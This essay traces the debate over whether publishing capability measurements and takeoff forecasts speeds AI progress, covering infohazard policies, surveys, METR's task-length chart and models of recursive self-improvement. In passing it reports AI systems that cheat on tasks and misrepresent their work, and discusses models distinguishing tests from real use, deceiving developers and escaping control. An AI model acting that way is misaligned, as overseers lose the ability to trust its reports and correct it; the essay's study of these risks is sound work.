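The discussion also showed how hard it is to find a harmless version of such work. One participant suggested studying whether AI systems can improve themselves, and thought there might be a decent case that the language models of the time would eventually stagnate. But publishing that result would only prompt developers to invent something else. The reader who had started the thread agreed that self-improvement was probably the clearest topic for the public, but conceded that work on it might advance AI capabilities.

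The sharpest objection to silence came from someone replying to the commenter with the unshared ideas. They argued that the "yolo-brigade", the people racing ahead with AI, were much better at thinking up mechanisms than "the folks in DC". Withholding an explanation would therefore keep it from politicians but not from developers, who could work it out for themselves.

This argument is persuasive about general mechanisms, because an engineer who builds AI systems can realise without reading a forum post that AI might help write the next training program. It is less persuasive about particular ideas, because a developer with a hundred plausible projects could still benefit from learning which one a careful outsider considers the most promising. Nobody could tell without seeing the commenter's ideas whether they were of that kind or whether developers had already tried them all.

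Someone in the thread recommended a draft report that modelled the speed of AI progress in terms of computing power, and the reader called it "the closest thing yet" to what they wanted. The report was already public, so at least one researcher had found a way to discuss the mechanism quantitatively.

### Conjecture's rules for technical ideas

Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment, wrote an *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) whose stated concern was information that would make AGI arrive sooner. The policy classed projects as secret (known only to named individuals), private (employees could discuss them with particular groups) or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret.

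Conjecture's policy listed five examples of presumed hazards. Three were obvious: code, a new technique, or a new theory leading to techniques that would train neural networks faster. The other two were revealing that Conjecture had used an already published technique to train networks faster, and revealing that it was interested in doing so. These are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, since they would show competitors which published techniques Conjecture thought were worth the effort.

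Conjecture limited knowledge of secrets even among its own staff, and used simple arithmetic to explain why. If each person keeps every secret with probability p, and people leak independently, the chance that thirty people all keep them is p^30. That is 74 percent if p is 99 percent, 21 percent if p is 95 percent, and 4 percent if p is 90 percent. A secret that everyone in a small company knows will therefore probably get out, even if each person is fairly reliable.

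The policy also made it difficult for one optimist to release something alone. To make a private project public, everyone working on it had to agree, and so did a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Hubinger, among others, as the outsiders. The most cautious member of the project could block publication, which is close to the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, but this also meant that one person's excessive fear could keep a useful result secret. Conjecture was aware of the drawbacks of secrecy, and estimated that 99 percent of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions and that their whole value comes from sharing them.

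Much like MIRI, Conjecture withheld usable technical methods, but it also withheld information about which known methods it found attractive. The policy covered only information about AGI capabilities and expressly excluded anything that might merely damage Conjecture's reputation. It did not mention forecasts or public warnings. As written, it would have allowed an employee to publish a scenario of an intelligence explosion, with dates, as long as the scenario did not reveal theories, techniques or plans for training networks faster.

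### Messages that might start a race

In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described how a warning about AI could backfire without revealing any technical information. He asked people who wanted to talk to others about AI to imagine trying to make a friend care about the risks. They need to convince the friend that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too quickly could be dangerous. They begin with AI's power, because the friend will not care about the danger without first believing AI could be powerful. But that point is also easier to understand, so the friend grasps it, misses the danger, and helps the people or country they like build powerful AI first.

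Karnofsky said the friend had adopted the "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI and so gets to make the important decisions. In the "caution" frame, the main worry is that a furious race could leave everyone worse off, because AI systems might develop dangerous goals and defeat humanity, or because people might rush to seize power and lock in their own values. Someone who thinks mostly about competition might try to speed up a company with trustworthy leaders, while someone who thinks mostly about caution might discourage investors from funding AI research at all. Karnofsky sympathized somewhat with both frames but expected people to overrate competition by default.

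He therefore considered two kinds of message risky to spread on their own. One emphasises that powerful AI is important and may be close. The other says that AI is dangerous without explaining how, or mentions only the dangers that are easiest to understand. People tend to take "dangerous" to mean "powerful", so a vague warning can also encourage a race. If they never understood the danger, they may later decide too soon that somebody has solved it and that developers can proceed at full speed.

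The evidence for this was thin. Karnofsky said he had seen something like the friend's story happen in "multiple significant instances", but that he shouldn't give specific examples. He was especially worried about national security officials, who he thought were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. As a well-connected grant-maker, he was well placed to see such reactions, but nobody else can check how many there were or whether those people would have joined the race anyway.

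His remedy was to explain more. He wanted people to spread the idea that an AI could turn against its own builders, because that gives them a reason to slow down. He also favored explaining how an AI system could come to have dangerous goals or deceive its developers, in as much detail as an audience could follow. His own series, *The Most Important Century*, argued that AI could transform the world very soon. He admitted he had been nervous about publishing it, and did not claim to be sure he had got the trade-offs right.

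Karnofsky's worry and the zero-day comparison both imply that some explanations are hazardous, but they lead to almost opposite advice about which ones to withhold. Karnofsky would have thought it risky to publish a short article saying only that AI will soon improve itself and change everything, while the forum commenter could have accepted it because it contained no dangerous mechanism. A long account of how each improvement would feed into the next, with a thorough explanation of why the resulting AI might escape its makers' control, could meet much of Karnofsky's concern and still contain exactly what the commenter wanted to leave out.

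### The argument for silence

None of these people set out the full case against explaining an intelligence explosion, but their remarks suggest three premises:

- Learning that an intelligence explosion is possible makes some people want to start one before anyone else does.
- Explaining how it would work convinces more people that it is possible.
- Developers can act on that conviction faster than governments can regulate them.

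If all three are true, an explanation may do more to speed up AI development than to make AI safer, even if the explanation is accurate and its author only wants to warn people.

Karnofsky's story supports the idea that the prospect of being first motivates builders. But whether it motivates a particular company depends on what else its leaders believe. If they also expect to lose control of the AI, they would gain nothing by being first, and the same explanation may make them more careful. Companies can also want to automate their research simply to save money, in which case a warning adds little to their motivation. Some people later argued that the harm from drawing attention to an intelligence explosion had already happened.

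*Where's the foom?* gives some support to the claim that a detailed explanation is more convincing. It was written to find a model because the existing arguments had not persuaded outsiders. Such an explanation might convince people it should be kept from, or people who need the warning. If developers already understand the mechanism from their own work, most of the people it newly convinces will be in the second group, such as officials, journalists and voters. Detail may not be what convinces them, however. The thread describes Clippy, a work of fiction by Gwern Branwen, as in many ways more convincing than anything else the search found, and mentions rereading it whenever doubts returned.

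Developers move faster than governments. A company can assign a team to a new project in a week, while a law may take years and an international agreement even longer. But governments' slowness is also a reason to warn them early. Suppose officials need five years to write and enforce good rules, and developers are six years away from an intelligence explosion. If researchers stay silent for two years while developers carry on as before, the rules take effect a year too late. If researchers speak immediately, and this brings the explosion forward by six months, the rules take effect six months before it. If speaking brings it forward by two years, the rules are also a year late, and everyone has less time to prepare.

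The argument for withholding an explanation therefore depends on how much publishing it would speed up each side, and nobody had measured either effect in these cases. Supporters of withholding could point to private anecdotes and to ideas they would not describe, while critics relied on a plausible guess about what developers already knew.

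## Weighing public understanding against faster AI progress

In July 2023, Paul Christiano tried to compare the two effects publicly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). He was the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and wrote the piece at the request of its evaluations team, ARC Evals, which tested whether existing language models could do dangerous things on their own. He argued that publishing what models can and cannot do makes the world safer, even if it also draws more money into AI. He wanted to share test tasks, results, and descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses. He also supported publishing small improvements to a system's design where they were hard to separate from the results. He knew the position was controversial among his readers, but said that hardly anyone had laid out the case against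 sharing.

ARC Evals, now called METR, warned on its page *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that publishing the full details of its methods could help people develop harmful capabilities. The day after Christiano's post, the team described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts and the design of the systems it had tested. Christiano thought the team should eventually publish much more.

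### Why understanding might matter more than speed

Christiano expected developers who underestimate their own models to take too few precautions. For example, how well a company should protect a model from theft depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also react mainly to dangerous capabilities, and clear evidence of them makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He thought these effects mattered most over the next few years, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

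The same information could also speed up AI progress by attracting investment or showing researchers which weaknesses to fix. Christiano thought both effects were real but fairly small. The people most excited about scaling up AI were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so each new enthusiast would add less than the last. He expected clarity and consensus to have more effect on government and company policy. People who work with language models every day also have a good sense of what the models can do, so they learn less from a written report than an official or a scientist in another field would.

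He also doubted that useful ideas went unnoticed because nobody publicized them. Within two months of GPT-3's release, people had independently come up with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, several times. People at OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. When people described their worst fears about acceleration to him, he often felt that the causes they proposed would explain far more than 100 percent of the variation in the pace of progress.

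Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI progress. At that ratio, if better understanding cut the risk by 20 percent, the faster progress would add back only 2 to 4 percent. He had not measured either quantity, and said the benefits were hard to quantify.

The claim about outsiders is plausible, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because investors are outsiders too. A fund manager may learn as much from a test result as a senator, and can act on it much sooner. Christiano answered that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns, but spending still had a great deal of room to grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading AI companies were deploying more capital, as a share of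 the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This growth is not evidence that published tests caused it, and each extra dollar may well have bought less progress than the one before, but it does suggest that enthusiasm in 2023 could still rise a great deal.

### A day now against a day later

Christiano also argued that speeding up AI now could slow it down later. He applied this mainly to language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task by choosing and taking one step after another. If companies spend billions on the models and only millions on turning them into agents, they leave many cheap improvements undone. When they eventually spend more on agents, they will make all of those improvements quickly. Making some of them earlier leaves fewer to make then. Buying computer chips now can also slow later progress. A company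 that buys every available chip today can train a bigger model next year, but to expand again it has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and after that for them to build new factories.

He guessed that speeding up progress by one day in 2023, through better agents, would give back about half a day later. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers will be able to study failures in systems much closer to the ones they fear, and governments will be paying more attention. The net effect, in units of one present day, is therefore

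net = (days returned × value of a later day) − 1.

With his two guesses, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the half-day people gain is worth as much as the whole day they lose. The acceleration does harm if people gain only 0.2 days, since 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6, and helps if they gain 0.9 days, since 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8.

| Days returned later | Net if a later day is worth 2 | Net if a later day is worth 4 |
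|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The last column is there because Christiano thought 2 might be too low. He considered a day of policy work in 2023 much better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Two doublings would make a later day worth four earlier ones.

Both inputs are guesses. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the days returned from 0 to 0.9, which spans a complete loss to a large gain. He added in a footnote that the number can be negative, and that it must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI one day closer. He thought it was above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quality and supply of chips. The 0.5 for agents therefore doesn't apply to AI investment in general.

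The two estimates also do not come from a single calculation, because the benefits of sharing could not be 5 to 10 times as large as a net harm of exactly zero. Christiano thought extra investment in general was harmful, but much less harmful than people feared.

Some people believe instead that progress has momentum, so speeding it up now also speeds it up later. Christiano thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI counted against this, but he did not set out the evidence. One commenter on his post pointed out that people who work on agents today will also be better at building them when stronger models arrive. Another noted that Christiano's argument depends on the next big jump in capabilities not being catastrophic, because after a catastrophe nobody could use the time that slower progress later was supposed to give back.

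Another reason Christiano did not worry much about agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents he had in mind divide a task into steps that a person can read and check. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers would probably get better agents by training them on whole tasks and rewarding success, which would make them hard to inspect. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference. Habryka's prediction has held up better. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, and today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. But the case for sharing information about capabilities does not depend on this point. Habryka still thought that sharing it was good overall,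 and Christiano agreed that a reader could reject his view of agents and accept the rest of his argument.

### Cotra's survey

Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers agreed with him, and said he would become more sceptical if a majority in some relevant community opposed sharing. Within weeks, Ajeya Cotra put a version of the question to some of these researchers. She was planning two calls for research proposals at Open Philanthropy, which she announced that November in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). One would fund benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language-model agents, and the other would fund studies and forecasts of language models' real-world effects. Open Philanthropy wanted the benchmarks to track extreme capabilities, including the ability to speed up AI research enormously by automating its bottlenecks.

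Cotra told the people she surveyed that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits outweighed this, because the results could convince people that AI was advancing quickly, if it was, and could support rules that require more precautions as models become more capable. She wanted to know whether going ahead would be a case of the unilateralist's curse, so she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI.

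Thirty of them replied. Asked for their considered view of the plan, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none were negative. Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 in favour and 11 torn. Most respondents therefore supported the plan, but many of them could see reasons not to.

Three of the published answers came from people who appear elsewhere in this history:

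- Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, and as confident as he ever gets about disputed questions of AI strategy. That was not very confident, since he also said he was not sure the plan would do more good than harm. He put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50 percent.
- Nate Soares had no idea. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do, but feared that tests would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test found something dangerous, and would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities.
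- Oliver Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the money paid for. A $5 million project to train leading models in a wide range of game environments seemed bad to him, while smaller projects costing less than $1 million were probably good. He was more confident that people should talk openly about the risk of extinction from AI.

A reader of the results objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she had chosen the 47 people herself, and her request began with "I want to launch". The replies were not anonymous either. These objections are serious because anyone who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to be agreeable. Soares and Habryka gave her critical answers under their own names, but others may have been more careful.

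Even if all 17 people who did not reply had opposed the plan, the 47 people asked would have split 25 in favour, 18 against and four undecided. The choice of those 47 is harder to correct for. Cotra hoped that a lopsided result would hold under any reasonable change to the list, but a list with many more people who shared Soares's doubts could have produced a quite different one.

The survey is also not fully independent of Christiano's post. He was one of the respondents, and Cotra disclosed that she was married to him. ARC Evals could not apply for the funding because of the marriage, but her email to respondents gave ARC Evals' recent work as an example of what she wanted to fund.

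Later events provide some evidence of a benefit. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported that developers or outside testers had used several of the benchmarks it funded to examine leading models before release, which is the kind of use Cotra was hoping for. This does not show whether the tests changed any company's decision, or how much the benchmarks helped developers improve their models.

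### From measurements to scenarios

Christiano's post and Cotra's survey dealt mainly with measurements of existing models. A scenario that assigns dates to an intelligence explosion describes systems nobody has built, and some of the arguments in the post and the survey apply to it better than others.

Christiano thought that trying to limit public understanding could itself be catastrophic, so people had to estimate the harm from silence as well as from publishing. This reasoning applies well to a scenario, which might prepare a government or might encourage a race. His point about audiences applies in part, since voters and officials need an explanation of the general mechanism more than developers do. If extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns, that also applies to enthusiasm from a scenario.

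His estimate that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harms does not carry over to forecasts. It depends on the information being accurate, and he appealed to the widespread presumption among scientists that more accurate information tends to reduce risk. Other people can check a test result by repeating the test, but they cannot check a forecast for 2027 or 2030 until that year, and by then companies and governments may have acted on a mistake. A vivid scenario may also persuade more people than a table of test results, which could increase both the benefit and the harm from drawing attention to AI.

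The timing argument also becomes weaker. Christiano's half-day figure was for one neglected kind of software. A popular scenario might instead increase spending on everything at once, including chip factories, and the broader its effect, the fewer days would be returned later. If none were returned, the acceleration would be a complete loss, however valuable later days may be.

A scenario is safer than a benchmark in one respect, though, because it doesn't give developers a score they can check every week to decide which changes to keep.

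The survey is the least applicable to publishing forecasts, because Cotra asked about funding particular projects. A respondent could have strongly approved of benchmarks and still thought it reckless to publish a month-by-month account of how AI takes over AI research. Habryka's remark about open discussion is the most relevant of the published answers, but he was talking about the risk of extinction in general.

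### The dispute after 2023

METR, formerly ARC Evals, later published the kind of result that Christiano had wanted people to see. In March 2025 it released a chart showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person, was doubling about every seven months. The chart became famous and revived the argument about acceleration.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026) is a post by someone who had contributed a task to METR's tests and had become less proud of it. As an example of how investors use METR's measurements, it points to two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, who cited them in January 2026 when they wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. The writer thought METR's chart was more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, who could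 see roughly what AI could do by using it, but conceded that it seemed to inform governments and was unsure whether its overall effect was bad.

The author also compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a target, which helped make the forecast come true. On this view, METR's chart was "both predicting and causing" progress. A commenter replied that the chart could not have affected the models it was based on, because they had been released before it. That is correct about the original trend, but the chart may have affected progress after March 2025.

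A METR researcher, speaking personally, accepted that the chart had probably created some hype but thought it did much more good than harm. The researcher argued that if the chart had mainly sped up recursive self-improvement, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents and would be setting targets on METR's scale in their plans. The researcher did not see this happening. METR had also tried to limit competition by not publishing a leaderboard and keeping many of its tasks private.

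These signs would reveal a company that was using the chart to guide its decisions, but not an investor who read about the trend and put more money into AI. The Sequoia article suggests this effect on investment but doesn't prove it, because Sequoia might have made the same investments without METR. The researcher and the critic were largely looking at different downsides, and neither had an estimate of their size.

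The closest thing to a later survey is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty described automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crosses them, but almost all 25 favoured some form of transparency. A common suggestion was mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

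The interviews also support Christiano's view that outsiders have more to learn, and suggest that "outsiders" includes many AI researchers. Researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work. Academics had often given it little thought, and one said that raising such ideas at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The evidence is limited, though, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, several of them through personal connections. Support for transparency also doesn't answer Cotra's question, since someone can want companies to report more without having worked out whether the reports would speed up AI.

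By 2026, measurements had become harder to separate from forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because some of the most informative measurements were of AI's contribution to AI research. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks could not show how much AI was speeding up AI development, and presented evidence from its own work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026.

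The scientists who signed that paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They explained openly how an intelligence explosion could happen, and asked policymakers to consider making companies report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. One proposed figure is how much of its research budget a company spends on people, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Economists need this breakdown to estimate whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

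Reports of this kind would reach officials without giving every investor and competitor the same information, so they might attract less unwanted attention than the publication Christiano defended in 2023. But the academics and voters who had heard least about the subject would learn little from them unless governments or auditors released some of the figures.

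## What the published takeoff forecasts contained

In 2023, while Christiano and Cotra were weighing the pros and cons of publishing measurements, one of Cotra's colleagues published a detailed forecast of how quickly AI might improve once it could help with its own development. Other researchers published several more over the next three years. The forecasts contained dates, growth rates and equations that were available to anyone, including people building AI.

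### Davidson's model of takeoff

In March 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, presented a draft report to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* links to a recording of the talk. This was probably the draft that someone recommended that spring to the reader who wanted a proper model of an intelligence explosion. Open Philanthropy published the report in June.

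Davidson asked how long AI would take to get from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. By "readily" he meant that organisations could profitably deploy the AI within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. He thought AI at the end point could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it had that goal.

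He measured the distance between the two in "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computation, each unit of computation counts as ten. His best guess was that fully capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20 percent of the tasks, but he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

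Developers can cross this gap with better algorithms, cheaper computation or bigger budgets. The three multiply together, so their growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in software quality + growth in computation per dollar + growth in spending.

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would take if people did all the work. Effective compute would grow by about half a power of ten per year, so four powers of ten would take 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. A more careful model, with some extra bottlenecks, gave about 12 years. He then let AI take over more and more of the research on software and chips, and enlarge the economy that pays for them. Takeoff then took about five years, so in this model the feedback from AI to its own development shortened takeoff by about seven years.

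These figures depend on inputs that nobody knows well, so Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median result was 2.9 years, with 10 percent of runs below 0.8 years and 10 percent above 12.5. He then used his judgment to adjust the results for things the model ignored, such as delays in deploying new AI. His own median was three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than about four months and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years. He expected AI that could match human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to lead to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because such AI would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold.

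Davidson published his assumptions and equations, and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI built a web page where anyone could change the inputs. This material is far more detailed than the claim that an intelligence explosion is possible. But the model represents every improvement in algorithms as a number that rises with research effort, so a developer can learn from it how much a better algorithm might help, but not how to find one.

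The report's short summary does not discuss whether publishing it might speed up AI. Davidson thanked Yudkowsky and Soares, who had kept MIRI's technical work secret, for feedback, along with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later published their own forecasts. People on both sides of the change described here had therefore seen at least some of this work by mid-2023, though they may not have approved of publishing it.

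### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totalling about 165 pages. He relied much less on formal modelling than Davidson did and much more on extending recent trends.

In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's models had advanced in four years from roughly the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). He attributed this to more computation and better algorithms, each adding about half an order of magnitude per year, and to changes that let models make fuller use of their abilities, such as giving them tools. If these trends continued, he expected a similar jump by 2027, which could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

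A company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. At half a power of ten per year, a decade of progress in algorithms amounts to a 100,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner thought the automated researchers could achieve this in a year or less. He acknowledged that they would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. But his forecast required research to go only ten times as fast, and he thought a workforce perhaps a million times as large could achieve that even if most of the extra labour was wasted.

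Aschenbrenner wrote the essays because he believed only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming. He said he had used public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and gossip. He published estimates and a mechanism for takeoff, but he wanted AI companies to guard their algorithmic secrets much more closely.

His essays illustrate the danger Karnofsky had described more clearly than Davidson's report does. He told American readers that superintelligence might be close and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, which is a plain statement of the "competition" frame. He also explained at length how people might lose control of such systems, as Karnofsky had recommended, but a reader could accept the case for winning the race and pay little attention to that risk.

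### Forethought's papers and the parameter r

In March 2025 Forethought published two papers on the subject. In the earlier one, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that the total research effort AI could supply was growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, and argued that AI could therefore drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They wanted people to start preparing for the consequences, such as new weapons and extreme concentrations of power, because some of the preparation could not wait until superintelligent AI could help. The paper is mostly about the effects on the rest of the world and contains little that an engineer could use.

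In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the feedback loop itself, asking what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Sceptics had often pointed out that chip factories take a long time to build, but that delay would not prevent an intelligence explosion if better software alone could sustain one.

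The researchers explained recursive self-improvement with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, it has found a way to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next halving takes six papers, which two copies can write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four copies can write in four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down.

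Suppose instead that each improvement takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first takes 2 months, the second 1.5 and the third 1.125, each three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many such improvements would take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total, so performance in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Eth and Davidson expected physical limits to slow real progress long before that, but perhaps only after enormous gains.

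The parameter r summarises which of these happens. It is the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the work researchers have ever done on the software. An improvement in what AI can do counts as a doubling of performance if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would.

If S is software performance and R is cumulative research, S grows in proportion to R^r. To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the last doubling also doubled the research force. The length of each doubling, as a multiple of the one before, is therefore

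2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last and progress accelerates. At r = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19 percent longer. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few take this many days:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 36 | 43 | 51 | 61 |
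| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Ten doublings, which improve performance about a thousandfold, take a little over six months at r = 1.2, ten months at r = 1 and about two years at r = 0.8. Progress can therefore be very fast even when r is below 1 and there is no explosion. Eth and Davidson pointed out that at r = 0.7 software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, which they thought might be similar to the recent pace of AI progress from software, chips and spending together.

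To estimate r before AI can do all the research, they used the record of human researchers. Epoch AI had found a median of 1.4 for image-recognition software, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. For image recognition, Epoch measured research input by counting the people who had published papers, so an exceptional scientist counted the same as a first-year student.

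Past researchers also got more chips for experiments every year, while the automated researchers in this thought experiment would not. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate from roughly 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2. The threshold for an explosion is 1, so the lower range is consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown. They called an explosion "at least decently likely" and said nobody could be confident either way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts still disagree because the existing estimates use flawed data and models.

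Eth and Davidson said that one of their main reasons for writing was "to alert people about the path we're potentially headed down", in the hope of changing course. They warned officials that most proposals for regulating AI relied on tracking chips, which would no longer be enough if software could improve very quickly on the chips a company already had. They suggested that companies measure their software progress and report it to trusted outsiders. Companies could also promise not to let AI push the whole field's software progress beyond a set speed, such as five times the recent pace, without strong precautions.

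The paper describes ways that automated researchers might cope with a shortage of chips, such as using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, or stopping an experiment as soon as the result is clear. Engineers at AI companies already used such methods. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A company or government with few chips might be more interested in the paper's conclusion that software alone could be enough to pull ahead than in these methods. Publishing that conclusion was therefore an attention hazard, though it was also the claim that regulators most needed to hear.

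### Why runaway growth is harder to get

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* questions whether growth could really run away as it does in such models. The usual starting point is the equation

dA/dt = k·A^r,

where A is the AI's capability, t is time and k is a constant. This r is an exponent and differs from the r in the table, although both have their threshold at 1. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, Eth and Davidson's r corresponds to an exponent of 2 − 1/r, so their 1.2 becomes about 1.17 and their 0.8 becomes 0.75. When the exponent is above 1, capability rises to infinity by a definite date. The 2026 paper's term for this is singular growth.

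This result depends partly on the choice of equation. If capability instead follows dA/dt = A·log A, it eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that growth is singular. An AI measure that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could continue that pattern forever without reaching infinity.

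A more serious problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI benefited from every discovery immediately. In practice, someone has to build or retrain the next system first. The 2026 paper calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If every loop takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite that year. Singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, requires the loops to shorten quickly. If the first takes six months and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. If they shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their total length grows without limit and growth is never singular. When the loops shorten fast enough, growth is singular even if each loop adds only the same fixed amount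 to capability.

Eth and Davidson had considered this obstacle and argued that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut the next training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If developers kept doing this, training time might eventually approach zero, so Eth and Davidson expected retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

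*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers this highly unlikely. Some loops are already very short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed model in seconds, but those improvements would probably soon run out unless the model itself changed. Better training methods take months to produce results, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops considerably without bringing any of them close to zero.

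The paper sketches a more plausible course in which growth speeds up while AI replaces slow human work, settles into a fast exponential once the loops stop getting shorter, and later levels off. This could still be dangerous, because research that went ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year.

The paper also suggests that regulators require leading companies to report their generation times, and warns that measuring returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. It contains no training method for developers to use, but it does identify shortening the loop as the crucial step. A developer could act on that, though companies already had good commercial reasons to train models faster.

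### How *AI 2027* was made

<br>

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which continued the story he had broken off in 2021. Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the team, wrote the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined that summer, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team also ran about 25 war games, in which players acted out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from about 100 people. War games can reveal moves the writers overlooked, but the players have nothing at stake, so the games are weak evidence of what a real president or chief executive would do.

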